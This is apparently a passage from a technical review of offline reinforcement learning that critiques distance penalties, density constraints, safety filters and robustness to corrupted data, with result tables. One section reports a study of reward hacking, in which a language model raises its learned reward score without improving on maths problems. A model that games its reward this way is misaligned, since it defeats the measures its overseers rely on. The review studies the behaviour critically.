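Suh and colleagues tested this last case with two sets of demonstrations that cross in the middle of a square. One set runs from the bottom left to the top right, and the other from the top left to the bottom right. They used SGP to plan a route from the bottom left to the bottom right, which no demonstration contains. SGP's route followed the first set to the crossing, then the second set to the bottom right.

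This kind of stitching works because SGP adds up the distances of single state-action pairs. If each action moves a point, the recorded actions at the crossing are "up and right" and "down and right", and switching from one to the other adds no penalty. A penalty on the distance between whole trajectories would have penalized the new route because it doesn't match any recorded trajectory.

Switching routes is harder for a system with momentum, because velocity is part of its state. Two cars that pass through the same spot in different directions are in different states, and a car that turns from one route to the other passes through velocities that neither set of data contains. Suh and colleagues present the test as a plot, without success rates, so it shows that stitching is possible but not how reliably it works.

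### Crossing a gap in the data

Stitching requires the recorded pieces to meet. Li and colleagues tested what happens when they don't by deleting the records in two strips on the way to the goal in the medium and large AntMaze tasks. Each strip was 2 units wide and about 10 long, and together they contained about a tenth of the data.

No chain of recorded transitions then crosses the strips, so temporal-difference updates can carry the goal's value from one side to the other only if the Q network generalises over the gap. The table gives scores before and after the deletion. "Play" and "diverse" are two ways of choosing where the recorded runs start.

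| Maze and data | CQL | IQL | DOGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, play | 65.2 → 10.7 | 70.4 → 10.2 | 80.6 → 33.2 |
| Medium, diverse | 54.0 → 8.5 | 74.6 → 7.6 | 77.6 → 40.2 |
| Large, play | 18.8 → 0 | 43.5 → 1.0 | 48.2 → 22.4 |
| Large, diverse | 31.6 → 0 | 45.6 → 5.2 | 36.4 → 14.6 |

CQL and IQL lost about 90% of their average score, and DOGE lost 55%. Li and colleagues call DOGE's remaining performance competitive, which is generous, but it's clearly better than that of CQL and IQL. DOGE's results also varied a lot between training runs. On the medium maze with play data, the standard deviation was 27.3 around a mean of 33.2, so probably only some runs learned to cross the gaps.

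DOGE is a distance method, so a distance constraint doesn't have to prevent this kind of generalisation. But DOGE limits only the actions taken in recorded states, so it never penalises the ant for being inside a strip. SGP would penalise it, though only mildly, because every position in a strip is within 1 unit of the edge. A soft penalty would still allow the crossing if the reward on the far side were large enough.

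The deleted strips were ordinary floor, whereas the missing region in the pit experiment was a trap. Neither dataset contains any information about which kind of gap it has.

### DOSER: sorting unfamiliar actions by where they lead

*Beyond Penalization* presents DOSER, a method that penalises only some unfamiliar actions and rewards others. It trains two diffusion models on the dataset, one for actions given the state and one for states. To check an action a, it adds noise and asks the action model to remove the noise in a single step. The score is the distance between the original action and the result:

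E(s,a) = ‖a − D(a + σε, σ, s)‖,

where D is the denoising network, ε is standard Gaussian noise and σ is a randomly drawn noise level. The action counts as unfamiliar if its score is above a chosen percentile of the scores for recorded actions. States get the same test from the other model.

Adding noise first helps with the blind spot in Boney and colleagues' penalty, the midpoint between two records. The noise moves a point off the midpoint, so the denoiser pulls it towards one of the records. With recorded actions at −1 and +1, a perfect denoiser gives these average scores:

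| Action | σ = 0.5 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| +1, recorded | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| 0, in the gap | 0.74 | 0.35 |

At σ = 0.5, the detector easily detects the gap. At σ = 2, it scores the gap as closer to the data than the data points themselves, because the denoiser returns roughly the data's average, 0. The paper argues that drawing σ at random makes detection more robust, but in a case like this, large noise levels would weaken it.

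For each unfamiliar action that the policy proposes, DOSER then does the following:

1. It samples ten familiar actions from the action model and keeps the one with the highest Q value, a*.
2. A dynamics model predicts the next state after the proposed action and after a*.
3. The proposed action counts as beneficial if it leads to a familiar state whose value V is at least as high as the value after a*. Otherwise it counts as detrimental.

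Training pulls the Q value of a detrimental action towards the lowest return possible in the task. If the lowest reward is −1 and γ = 0.99, that is −100. A beneficial action gets the target

η [Q(s,a*) + V(s′) − V(s*′)],

where s′ and s*′ are the predicted next states after the proposed action and after a*, and η is slightly below 1.

This target leaves out the immediate reward. Suppose a* is worth 9.5 and leads to a state worth 9, while the unfamiliar action leads to a state worth 12. The target is nearly 12.5. But if the unfamiliar action earns 4 less immediate reward than a* because it needs a violent movement, it's worth only about 8.5, and a* is the better choice.

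DOSER also relies on the dynamics model's predictions for unfamiliar actions, where such models are least reliable. Checking the next state catches some errors. In the pit experiment, DOSER would reject a step that lands in the pit, but it would reward one long enough to land on the far side, even if the real vehicle would get stuck on the way.

The theory avoids this problem by assuming that the dynamics model's error is bounded for every state and action. Its conclusion is that DOSER approaches the optimal policy as the errors of the model, the detector and the function approximation vanish. That can't be true in general, because even a perfect detector would reject an excellent action that leads through an unfamiliar state.

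#### How well the detector and the sorting work

The toy test uses positions from −10 to 10 and steps from −1 to 1, with a reward for being close to zero. The data come from optimal actions with a little or a lot of added noise. The diffusion score separated familiar from unfamiliar pairs of position and step across the whole space. An ensemble of dynamics models and Monte Carlo dropout often failed to detect unfamiliar pairs. A variational autoencoder did better than both but worse than the diffusion score.

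The DOSER paper says the ensemble failed because it conflates epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. But as in DARL's similar test, the networks' predictions may have agreed because they were right, so the result doesn't show which detector better predicts errors.

On nine D4RL locomotion datasets, DOSER averaged 93.2, against 93.0 for A2PR, the best competitor in the comparison. On two tasks where a robot hand turns a pen, the lead was larger, 83.6 against 72.7 for the next best method. The most useful result for the objection comes from removing parts of DOSER:

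| Version | Average over nine datasets |
|---|---|
| Penalises every unfamiliar action | 91.6 |
| Penalises only detrimental actions | 92.1 |
| Also rewards beneficial actions | 93.2 |

Rejecting every unfamiliar action lowered the score by only 1.6 points. The largest difference was 4.2 points, on HalfCheetah's replay dataset. So either there are few good decisions outside these datasets, or DOSER doesn't find them.

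### Learning without a penalty

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* takes the more radical position that a learner shouldn't penalise uncertainty at all. It argues for this with a choice between two slot machines. The data contain many pulls of machine A, which pays 1 with probability 0.5, and none of machine B. A cautious learner assumes B is as bad as the data allow, so it always plays A. A Bayesian learner averages over the possible versions of B.

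The average matters because the learner can react to what it sees. Suppose B pays out either 20% or 80% of the time, with equal probability, and ten pulls are enough to tell which. Over 100 pulls, always playing A earns 50 on average. Trying B first earns 80 if B is good, which is 30 more than A, and 47 if B is bad, which is 3 less, so the average is 63.5.

The argument depends on mistakes doing little harm. Each pull of a bad B loses 0.3 units on average and doesn't affect the next pull. But a robot that falls over may not get another try, and neither may a patient given the wrong treatment. The paper recommends its approach where the policy can adapt during use, and suggests restoring the penalty where safety is critical.

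#### What replaces the penalty

The paper's algorithm, NEUBAY, trains 100 dynamics models and treats each as one way the world might be. Each imagined trajectory uses one model throughout. The policy's weights stay fixed after training, but it has a memory of the episode so far, so it can learn to recognise which world it is in and act accordingly.

Without a penalty, something else has to control overestimated Q values. NEUBAY uses long imagined trajectories. Over H steps, the target for the starting pair is in effect

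r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(H−1) r_H + γ^H Q(s_H, a_H).

The Q function's estimate enters the target only at the end of the H imagined steps, where it is multiplied by γ^H. With γ = 0.99, an overestimate of 100 still adds 95 to the target after 5 steps, but 53 after 64, 7.6 after 256 and 0.6 after 512. The rest of the target is the sum of discounted imagined rewards, so the method reduces the effect of errors in the Q function but introduces errors from the dynamics model.

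Two measures limit the model's errors. Layer normalisation rescales the network's hidden features to a fixed length, which caps how far a single predicted step can move the state. Errors can still accumulate, but predictions no longer grow uncontrollably. NEUBAY also stops a trajectory when the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the dataset. In most tasks with 1,000-step episodes, the 75th percentile of trajectory length was between 64 and 512 steps.

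NEUBAY still keeps the imagined experience where the data support the model. When a policy reaches a region where the model is uncertain, NEUBAY ends the simulation instead of reducing the policy's reward.

#### Where it wins and loses

The NEUBAY paper sorts 33 datasets by quality and coverage, and counts how often NEUBAY is among the best methods:

| Data | Datasets | NEUBAY among the best |
|---|---|---|
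| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

This partly fits the slot-machine argument. NEUBAY does well on varied data and reasonably well on poor data, but it struggles on narrow data, where a cautious learner has the most unexplored options to miss. When the data vary so little, the 100 models may be an unrepresentative sample of the possible worlds.

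It's also unclear how much the policy's ability to adapt contributes. When the researchers removed its memory, the average score fell only from 80.1 to 75.8 on D4RL locomotion and rose from 64.7 to 66.8 on NeoRL. On these two benchmarks, the long trajectories probably matter more than the Bayesian reasoning. But on the four AntMaze tasks where NEUBAY scored above zero, removing the memory cut the average from 43.2 to 1.3.

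AntMaze is also the most striking case against the penalty. On the same four tasks, even the smallest penalty on disagreement cut the average from 43.2 to 5.0. But LEQ, a cautious method, has the best model-based average on AntMaze, far above NEUBAY's. Caution therefore doesn't prevent good results there, although this penalty did in this algorithm.

### Expert, mixed and mediocre data

The limit λU(x*) explains much of this pattern. When an expert produced the data, the best plan is probably close to the records, so U(x*) is small and the penalty does little harm. Leaving the data is risky because the model was trained on little else. The results mostly fit this explanation. In the NEUBAY experiments, heavy penalties barely affected performance on the medium-expert datasets. In DOSER's tests on HalfCheetah, the medium-expert data needed a stricter threshold and a larger penalty weight than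 the more varied datasets did.

With broad, mixed data, most actions are close to some record, so a nearest-point penalty rarely rules them out. The difficulty is following the good records rather than the common ones. Li and colleagues mixed between 1% and 20% of medium-expert data into random HalfCheetah data. DOGE improved more than TD3+BC, which trained unstably and has to imitate every record, good or bad. PRDC's success in lineworld, where the useful action was rare, also suggests that a distance penalty lets a policy follow rare good records.

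Mediocre or poor data are the hard case, because the best plan may be far from the data, where the model may be wrong. Heavy penalties made NEUBAY perform significantly worse on six of eight low-quality datasets, but a well-chosen penalty roughly doubled its score on random Hopper data.

The need for a penalty also differed between two medium-quality datasets, both collected by a partly trained policy controlling a simulated robot. On Hopper, the best penalty almost doubled NEUBAY's score. On Walker2d, NEUBAY scored 106.4 without any penalty, more than the best earlier method's 95.5, though with a standard deviation of 23. So knowing what kind of policy collected the data is not enough to decide how strong the penalty should be.

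### Caution before online training

Caution might also do harm later, if training continues with new trials. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report this for language models in *Pessimism's Paradox*. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train a 14-billion-parameter model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They tried three values of the setting that controls how strongly DPO holds the model to its original behaviour, then trained each version further to raise its score from a learned reward model, an ensemble of three smaller networks.

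The concern was reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward model score without getting better at the task. The researchers measured real performance as the share of school mathematics problems answered correctly. Their damage score adds up the amounts by which the learned reward grew more than real performance, with both measured relative to their starting values.

| DPO setting | Damage score | Reward models' disagreement | Distance from reward data |
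|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 (least cautious) | 31.1 | 1.80 | about 0.175 |
| 1.00 | 43.0 | 2.03 | not given |
| 2.38 (most cautious) | 145.8 | 2.09 | about 0.163 |

The evidence is weak. Three values would fall in this order by chance one time in six. The setting also controlled the strength of a penalty in the online phase, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of offline caution. The proposed mechanism is that caution makes the model's answers less varied, but the measured entropy, a standard measure of variety, was almost the same in all three versions. The proof in the appendix implies that entropy rises with caution, the opposite of the proposition it is meant to support.

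A more serious problem with the damage score is that the least cautious run may look harmless partly because of its starting point. In that run, the gap between learned and real reward fell as low as −3 million. That would happen if the model's measured accuracy started at zero, because the formula would then divide later accuracy by a tiny constant. A large negative gap means that real performance grew more than the learned reward, but the score counts every negative gap as zero.

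Even a solid result would be only indirect evidence about distance penalties. DPO limits how far the probabilities of answers move from those of an earlier model, while a distance penalty measures how far a decision is from recorded examples. The harm also arises during online training, which a purely offline learner doesn't do. In the robotics experiment on optimistic and cautious policies, the cautious ones did better with further training in the real environment, as long as the task stayed the same.

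The last two columns of the table are more relevant. The most cautious model's answers were slightly closer to the reward models' training data, yet the reward models' scores for them differed more. Sahoo and colleagues measured distance to the average of that data. Like DOGE's distance, this can be small where there are no records. Distance to the nearest training example might have given a different result.

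## Does the constraint hold over many steps and outside simulation?

An action can be close to the data and still lead to a state where every available action is far from it. For example, recordings of a walking robot often stop when it falls, so the last step before a fall may be common in the data while the states after it are almost absent. A penalty on the current state and action doesn't account for this. Planning ahead helps only within the planning horizon, which was five steps for SGP on D4RL.

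### The lowest density ahead

Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, constrain the lowest data density that the system will have to pass through later, assuming it makes the best choices from then on. Let E(s,a) = −log p(s,a), so that rare pairs have a high E. The Lyapunov density model (LDM) is a function G that satisfies

G(s,a) = max{ E(s,a), min over a′ of G(s′,a′) },

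where s′ is the next state. The minimum picks the best continuation, and the maximum keeps the worst point on it. To find G, start with G = E and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. Each round takes one more future step into account.

Suppose a car at a junction can take a lane or a road, and stays on whichever it takes. The recorded drivers often entered the lane, but the recordings usually end there.

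| State and action | Density | E | G | Lowest density ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junction, take the lane | 0.45 | 0.80 | 4.61 | 0.01 |
| Junction, take the road | 0.25 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0.25 |
| Lane, continue | 0.01 | 4.61 | 4.61 | 0.01 |
| Road, continue | 0.29 | 1.24 | 1.24 | 0.29 |

A rule that requires a density of at least 0.1 at the current step allows both choices at the junction. The same rule applied to G allows only the road.

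A longer planning horizon doesn't remove the problem, as Kang and colleagues show with an example that works for any horizon. With a horizon of three steps, the positions run from −3 to 3 and the agent starts at 0. The data contain steps to the left from 0, −1 and −2, and steps to the right from 0, 1 and 2, each with probability 1/8. At −3 the recorded agent stays still, also with probability 1/8. At 3 the remaining 1/8 is spread over, say, 100 actions. Moving right earns a reward, so a planner that checks the density of the next three steps goes right. At 1 and 2 the only recorded action is another step right, so the agent ends up at 3, where every action has a probability of 1/800 or less. This happens even if the planner knows the dynamics and the densities exactly, whereas a planner with the LDM constraint goes left.

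If G is exact and the dynamics are deterministic, an agent that starts with G at or below −log c can keep the density at or above c forever. The recursion doesn't require E to be a log density, so distance to the nearest record could replace it, although Kang and colleagues tested only densities.

How much of the data remains usable depends on the behaviour policy. Kang and colleagues computed G for a system that spirals outwards unless a controller stabilises it. When the recorded actions were random and mostly small, the system could stay at a high density only in a very small region near the centre. When the actions came from a noisy stabilising controller, most of the high-density region remained usable, because the data contained the necessary corrections.

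In practice, a network has to learn G from the dataset, much as it would learn a Q function. Taking the minimum over actions then tends to select actions whose G is underestimated, just as taking the maximum in Q-learning tends to select overestimated values. Kang and colleagues add CQL's conservative term to counter this. They also allow a discount factor, which reduces the weight of distant dangers. With γ = 0.99, a density of 0.001 that lies 100 steps ahead counts as about 0.08.

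The error bound is loose. After long training, the average error in G is at most Rε/(1 − γ), where ε is the fitting error per update and R is the largest factor by which the density can rise from any starting pair. With R = 100, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 100, while the lane and the road in the table differ by only about 3.

The tests simulated a hopping robot, a lunar lander and a patient whose blood glucose had to stay near a target. A planner with no constraint rarely succeeded. Constraints on current density or ensemble disagreement helped, and the LDM did best in all three environments when each method used its best threshold. The threshold mattered a lot. The hopper fell over with a loose threshold, stood still with a strict one and reached its goal with one in between. Picking the best threshold required trials in the simulator, as picking λ does.

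### Getting back after a push

A gust of wind can push a robot into states outside the training data, whatever its policy does. In *Variational OOD State Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Jiang and Tan (2026) train a policy to return to states the data covers. Their method, Density-Aware Safety Perception (DASP), adds noise to recorded states, has the policy choose an action in each noisy state, and predicts the next state. The policy's objective is its usual Q value plus a bonus for reaching a next state with higher data density. The bonus stops growing once the density is high enough, so the policy doesn't get a larger bonus for reaching the most common states.

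(In the published formula the bonus is a clipped training loss, which is lower for familiar states, so maximising it would lead away from the data. The values that Jiang and colleagues report are possible only if the bonus has a minus sign.)

Earlier correction methods were either stricter, like SDC, which makes the policy's next states match those of the behaviour policy, or needed more parts, like OSR, which relies on a separately trained dynamics model. DASP uses a single model for both the prediction and the density, but it looks only one step ahead. One step would be enough at the junction, because the lane is rare in the data, but not if the lane began with a well-recorded stretch.

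Jiang and colleagues tested recovery by pushing three simulated robots. The table shows normalised scores without pushes and with large ones. The RORL method smooths its value estimates.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| RORL | 66.8 → 35.4 | 104.8 → 82.1 | 102.4 → 71.8 |
| SDC | 47.1 → 34.0 | 91.3 → 75.5 | 81.1 → 65.3 |
| OSR-10 | 67.1 → 50.8 | 105.5 → 94.7 | 102.0 → 88.6 |
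| DASP | 70.4 → 54.6 | 108.6 → 89.5 | 108.6 → 89.1 |

Across three strengths of push, DASP had the highest score in seven of nine tests, mostly by about a point or less. But it also started from higher scores, and it lost a larger share of its starting score than OSR-10 did in eight of the nine tests. The paper's percentages make DASP look better because they imply lower starting scores than its main table gives, such as 68.7 instead of 70.4 on HalfCheetah. DASP is a strong method overall, but these results don't show that it recovers better than OSR-10.

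### Safety filters in a latent space

A safety filter leaves the task to another policy and steps in only when a proposed action looks dangerous. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, build one, called UNISafe, on the latents of a camera-based world model. Leaving out a discount, its value function satisfies

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′) }.

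The margin ℓ is negative if a classifier detects a failure or if the model's uncertainty is above a threshold. The recursion for V is the LDM's with the signs reversed and known failures added. If V falls too low after a proposed action, a fallback policy takes over.

UNISafe measures uncertainty by the disagreement among an ensemble, after removing the part due to predicted noise. Seo and colleagues compared this with density estimates on a simulated car, using training trajectories that never entered the unsafe region. With a density estimate on the predicted latent alone, the filter classified 44% of unsafe states as safe. Including the action in the estimate reduced this to 12%, and using the ensemble instead reduced it to 5%. The density of a predicted state can be misleading because a world model may respond to an unfamiliar action by predicting a familiar state. In one case, the model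 predicted that a car driving into an unrecorded obstacle would jump to a safe place.

In a second simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one:

| Filter | Failed | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 30% | 1% |
| Trained with CQL's loss | 33% | 4% |
| Trained with COMBO's loss | 41% | 12% |
| UNISafe, density estimate | 24% | 10% |
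| UNISafe, ensemble | 20% | 8% |

Seo and colleagues also trained a policy with the soft penalty r − λu on the same block task, using the same kind of ensemble uncertainty. It failed in 63% of trials, and in 95% when the blocks varied in size, weight and friction. Adding the filter reduced these failure rates to 26% and 36%, although many more trials then ran out of time. They tried only λ = 0.5, so a larger penalty might have done better. But unlike a soft penalty, the filter overrides a risky action however large the reward.

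In the hardware test, a real robot arm had to pull a block from a Jenga tower and place it on top. The training data were 720 trajectories, 90 of them failures. Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had toppled the tower. The tower fell in 8% of the replays with UNISafe, compared with 82% with a filter that recognised only known failures. The tower always started in about the same arrangement, so the test doesn't show how UNISafe would handle a different one.

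The conformal threshold guarantees that the filter will rarely flag familiar transitions as unfamiliar. Safety requires that the filter rarely accept unfamiliar transitions as familiar, which the threshold does not guarantee. The filter also assumes that the robot starts in a familiar state. If even the fallback action is too uncertain, the system stops and waits for a person. This is reasonable for a robot arm beside a tower of blocks, but not for an aircraft in flight.

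### Pushing a real box

Suh and colleagues tested SGP on a robot that pushed a box across a table. About 100 demonstrations gave 750 transitions. The state consisted of 12 numbers giving the positions of the pusher and five motion-capture markers on the box. The markers can't move relative to one another, but the learned dynamics model didn't enforce this.

The planner looked four steps ahead with λ = 0.01. The cost was based on the squared distance between the markers and their goal positions. The table gives averages and standard deviations over five trials.

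| Goal | SGP | No penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 8.86 ± 4.54 | 51.18 ± 6.93 |
| Centre | 7.74 ± 2.23 | 35.93 ± 1.18 |
| Right | 9.05 ± 3.45 | 61.40 ± 3.82 |

The differences are far larger than the spread between trials. Without the penalty, the predicted markers drifted out of formation, so the planner was using marker positions that were impossible for a real box. The penalty pulled the markers back into formation. The same demonstrations worked for all three goals because only the reward had to change.

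As in the pixel task, most errors are easy to recognise, because the box's markers have ten coordinates while a box on a table has only three degrees of freedom, two for position and one for rotation. A model that predicted the box's position and angle directly would have avoided this error without any penalty. The trial had no ensemble for comparison.

Time pressure was low too. Suh and colleagues treat the box as stopping when the pusher stops, so SGP's one to two seconds of computing per iteration only made the task take longer, whereas a walking robot would fall over in that time. The task also has few dead ends, since a robot that has pushed a box too far can usually push it back.

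### Treating sepsis on paper

Wanjari applied Geo-IQL, which subtracts a penalty from the rewards of isolated records, to data on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The data come from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records. At each step the policy chooses one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Nobody used the policy to treat patients, so the study compares its choices with the clinicians'.

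| Measure | IQL | Geo-IQL |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with clinicians, all steps | 68.7% | 64.2% |
| Agreement in the last few steps | 75.0% | 86.4% |
| Deviation in vasopressor dose | 0.496 | 0.572 |
| Deviation in fluid dose | 0.020 | 0.046 |
| Agreement on extreme treatments | 98.4% | 97.9% |
| Estimated improvement in Q | −0.017 | +0.014 |

Wanjari concludes that Geo-IQL improves on the clinicians' treatment while staying safe. The evidence for improvement is the last row, the average of Q(s, policy's action) − Q(s, clinician's action), where Q is the policy's own learned Q function. If Q overestimates an unusual dose, the policy will tend to choose that dose, and the choice will appear as an improvement. In the five-action example from the beginning, a policy that picked the overrated action D instead of A would show an improvement of 3.5 while actually losing 4. The two methods' figures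 are also not on the same scale, because the methods have different Q functions and Geo-IQL's is learned from penalised rewards.

The rise in agreement at the end of treatment is also hard to interpret. The measure includes patients who died, and copying the last treatments of a dying patient isn't evidence of good care. Even among survivors, agreement shows only that the policy resembles the clinicians, not that it outperforms them. The results include no spread across training runs or estimate of survival, although the conclusion refers to patient outcomes.

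Hospital records raise a further problem that no distance penalty can solve. Clinicians give higher doses to patients who look sicker, and they judge this partly from signs that the database may not contain. High doses can then appear to cause deaths that the illness caused. These records are genuine and may have many close neighbours, but a policy trained on them can still wrongly learn to avoid high doses.

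### Staying close to false records

The error bound behind distance penalties assumes that the dataset contains the true outcome of each recorded action. Suppose the true next position is 3 but a faulty sensor recorded 1. A model that fits this record perfectly has a measured error of 0 but a true error of 2, and the distance penalty at that data point is 0.

Wrongly recorded actions can also make unsupported actions appear supported. In the steering example, if an error changes one recorded action from +1 to 0, the dataset contains a record of driving straight at the tree, paired with the outcome of steering right. A nearest-point penalty draws the policy toward this record as readily as toward a true one. Averaging over the ten nearest records, as in Geo-IQL, would at least penalise a false record that has no close neighbours.

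Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, measured how false records affect other offline methods. They altered 30% of the transitions in D4RL's replay data for three simulated robots, changing the states, actions, rewards or next states in separate tests. Some changes were random and others chosen to do as much damage as possible. They then ran the trained policies in the normal simulator.

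| Method | Score, random changes | Loss, random changes | Loss, deliberate changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 23.7 | 0.4% | 13.4% |
| EDAC | 23.5 | 68.5% | 71.2% |
| CQL | 35.5 | 42.3% | 66.8% |
| IQL | 43.6 | 31.2% | 46.0% |
| RIQL | 60.0 | 17.0% | 22.0% |

EDAC, which does very well on clean data, scored no better than imitation. Random changes barely lowered imitation's score, probably because random errors in the recorded actions partly cancel out. Learning values is more vulnerable, because a false next state produces a false target. With random changes to the next states, CQL, EDAC and IQL all scored below 2 on Hopper.

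None of these methods uses a distance penalty, so the experiment doesn't measure how much a method that does would lose. But PRDC and similar methods also learn a Q function from recorded next states, and their penalty can't distinguish false records from true ones.

Yang and colleagues' method, RIQL, reduces the influence of suspicious records. It trains several Q networks and uses a low quantile of their estimates, which lowers the value of recorded actions on which the networks disagree. Altered records tend to cause more disagreement than clean ones. RIQL also replaces the squared error with the Huber loss, which grows only linearly for large errors, so a few extreme targets have less influence. Removing the Huber loss hurt performance more than removing any other component.

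*Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (2025) uses the same kinds of corruption but also considers false records in the data a policy collects after offline training. If the faulty sensor is still on the robot, new trials will produce records with the same errors as the old ones.
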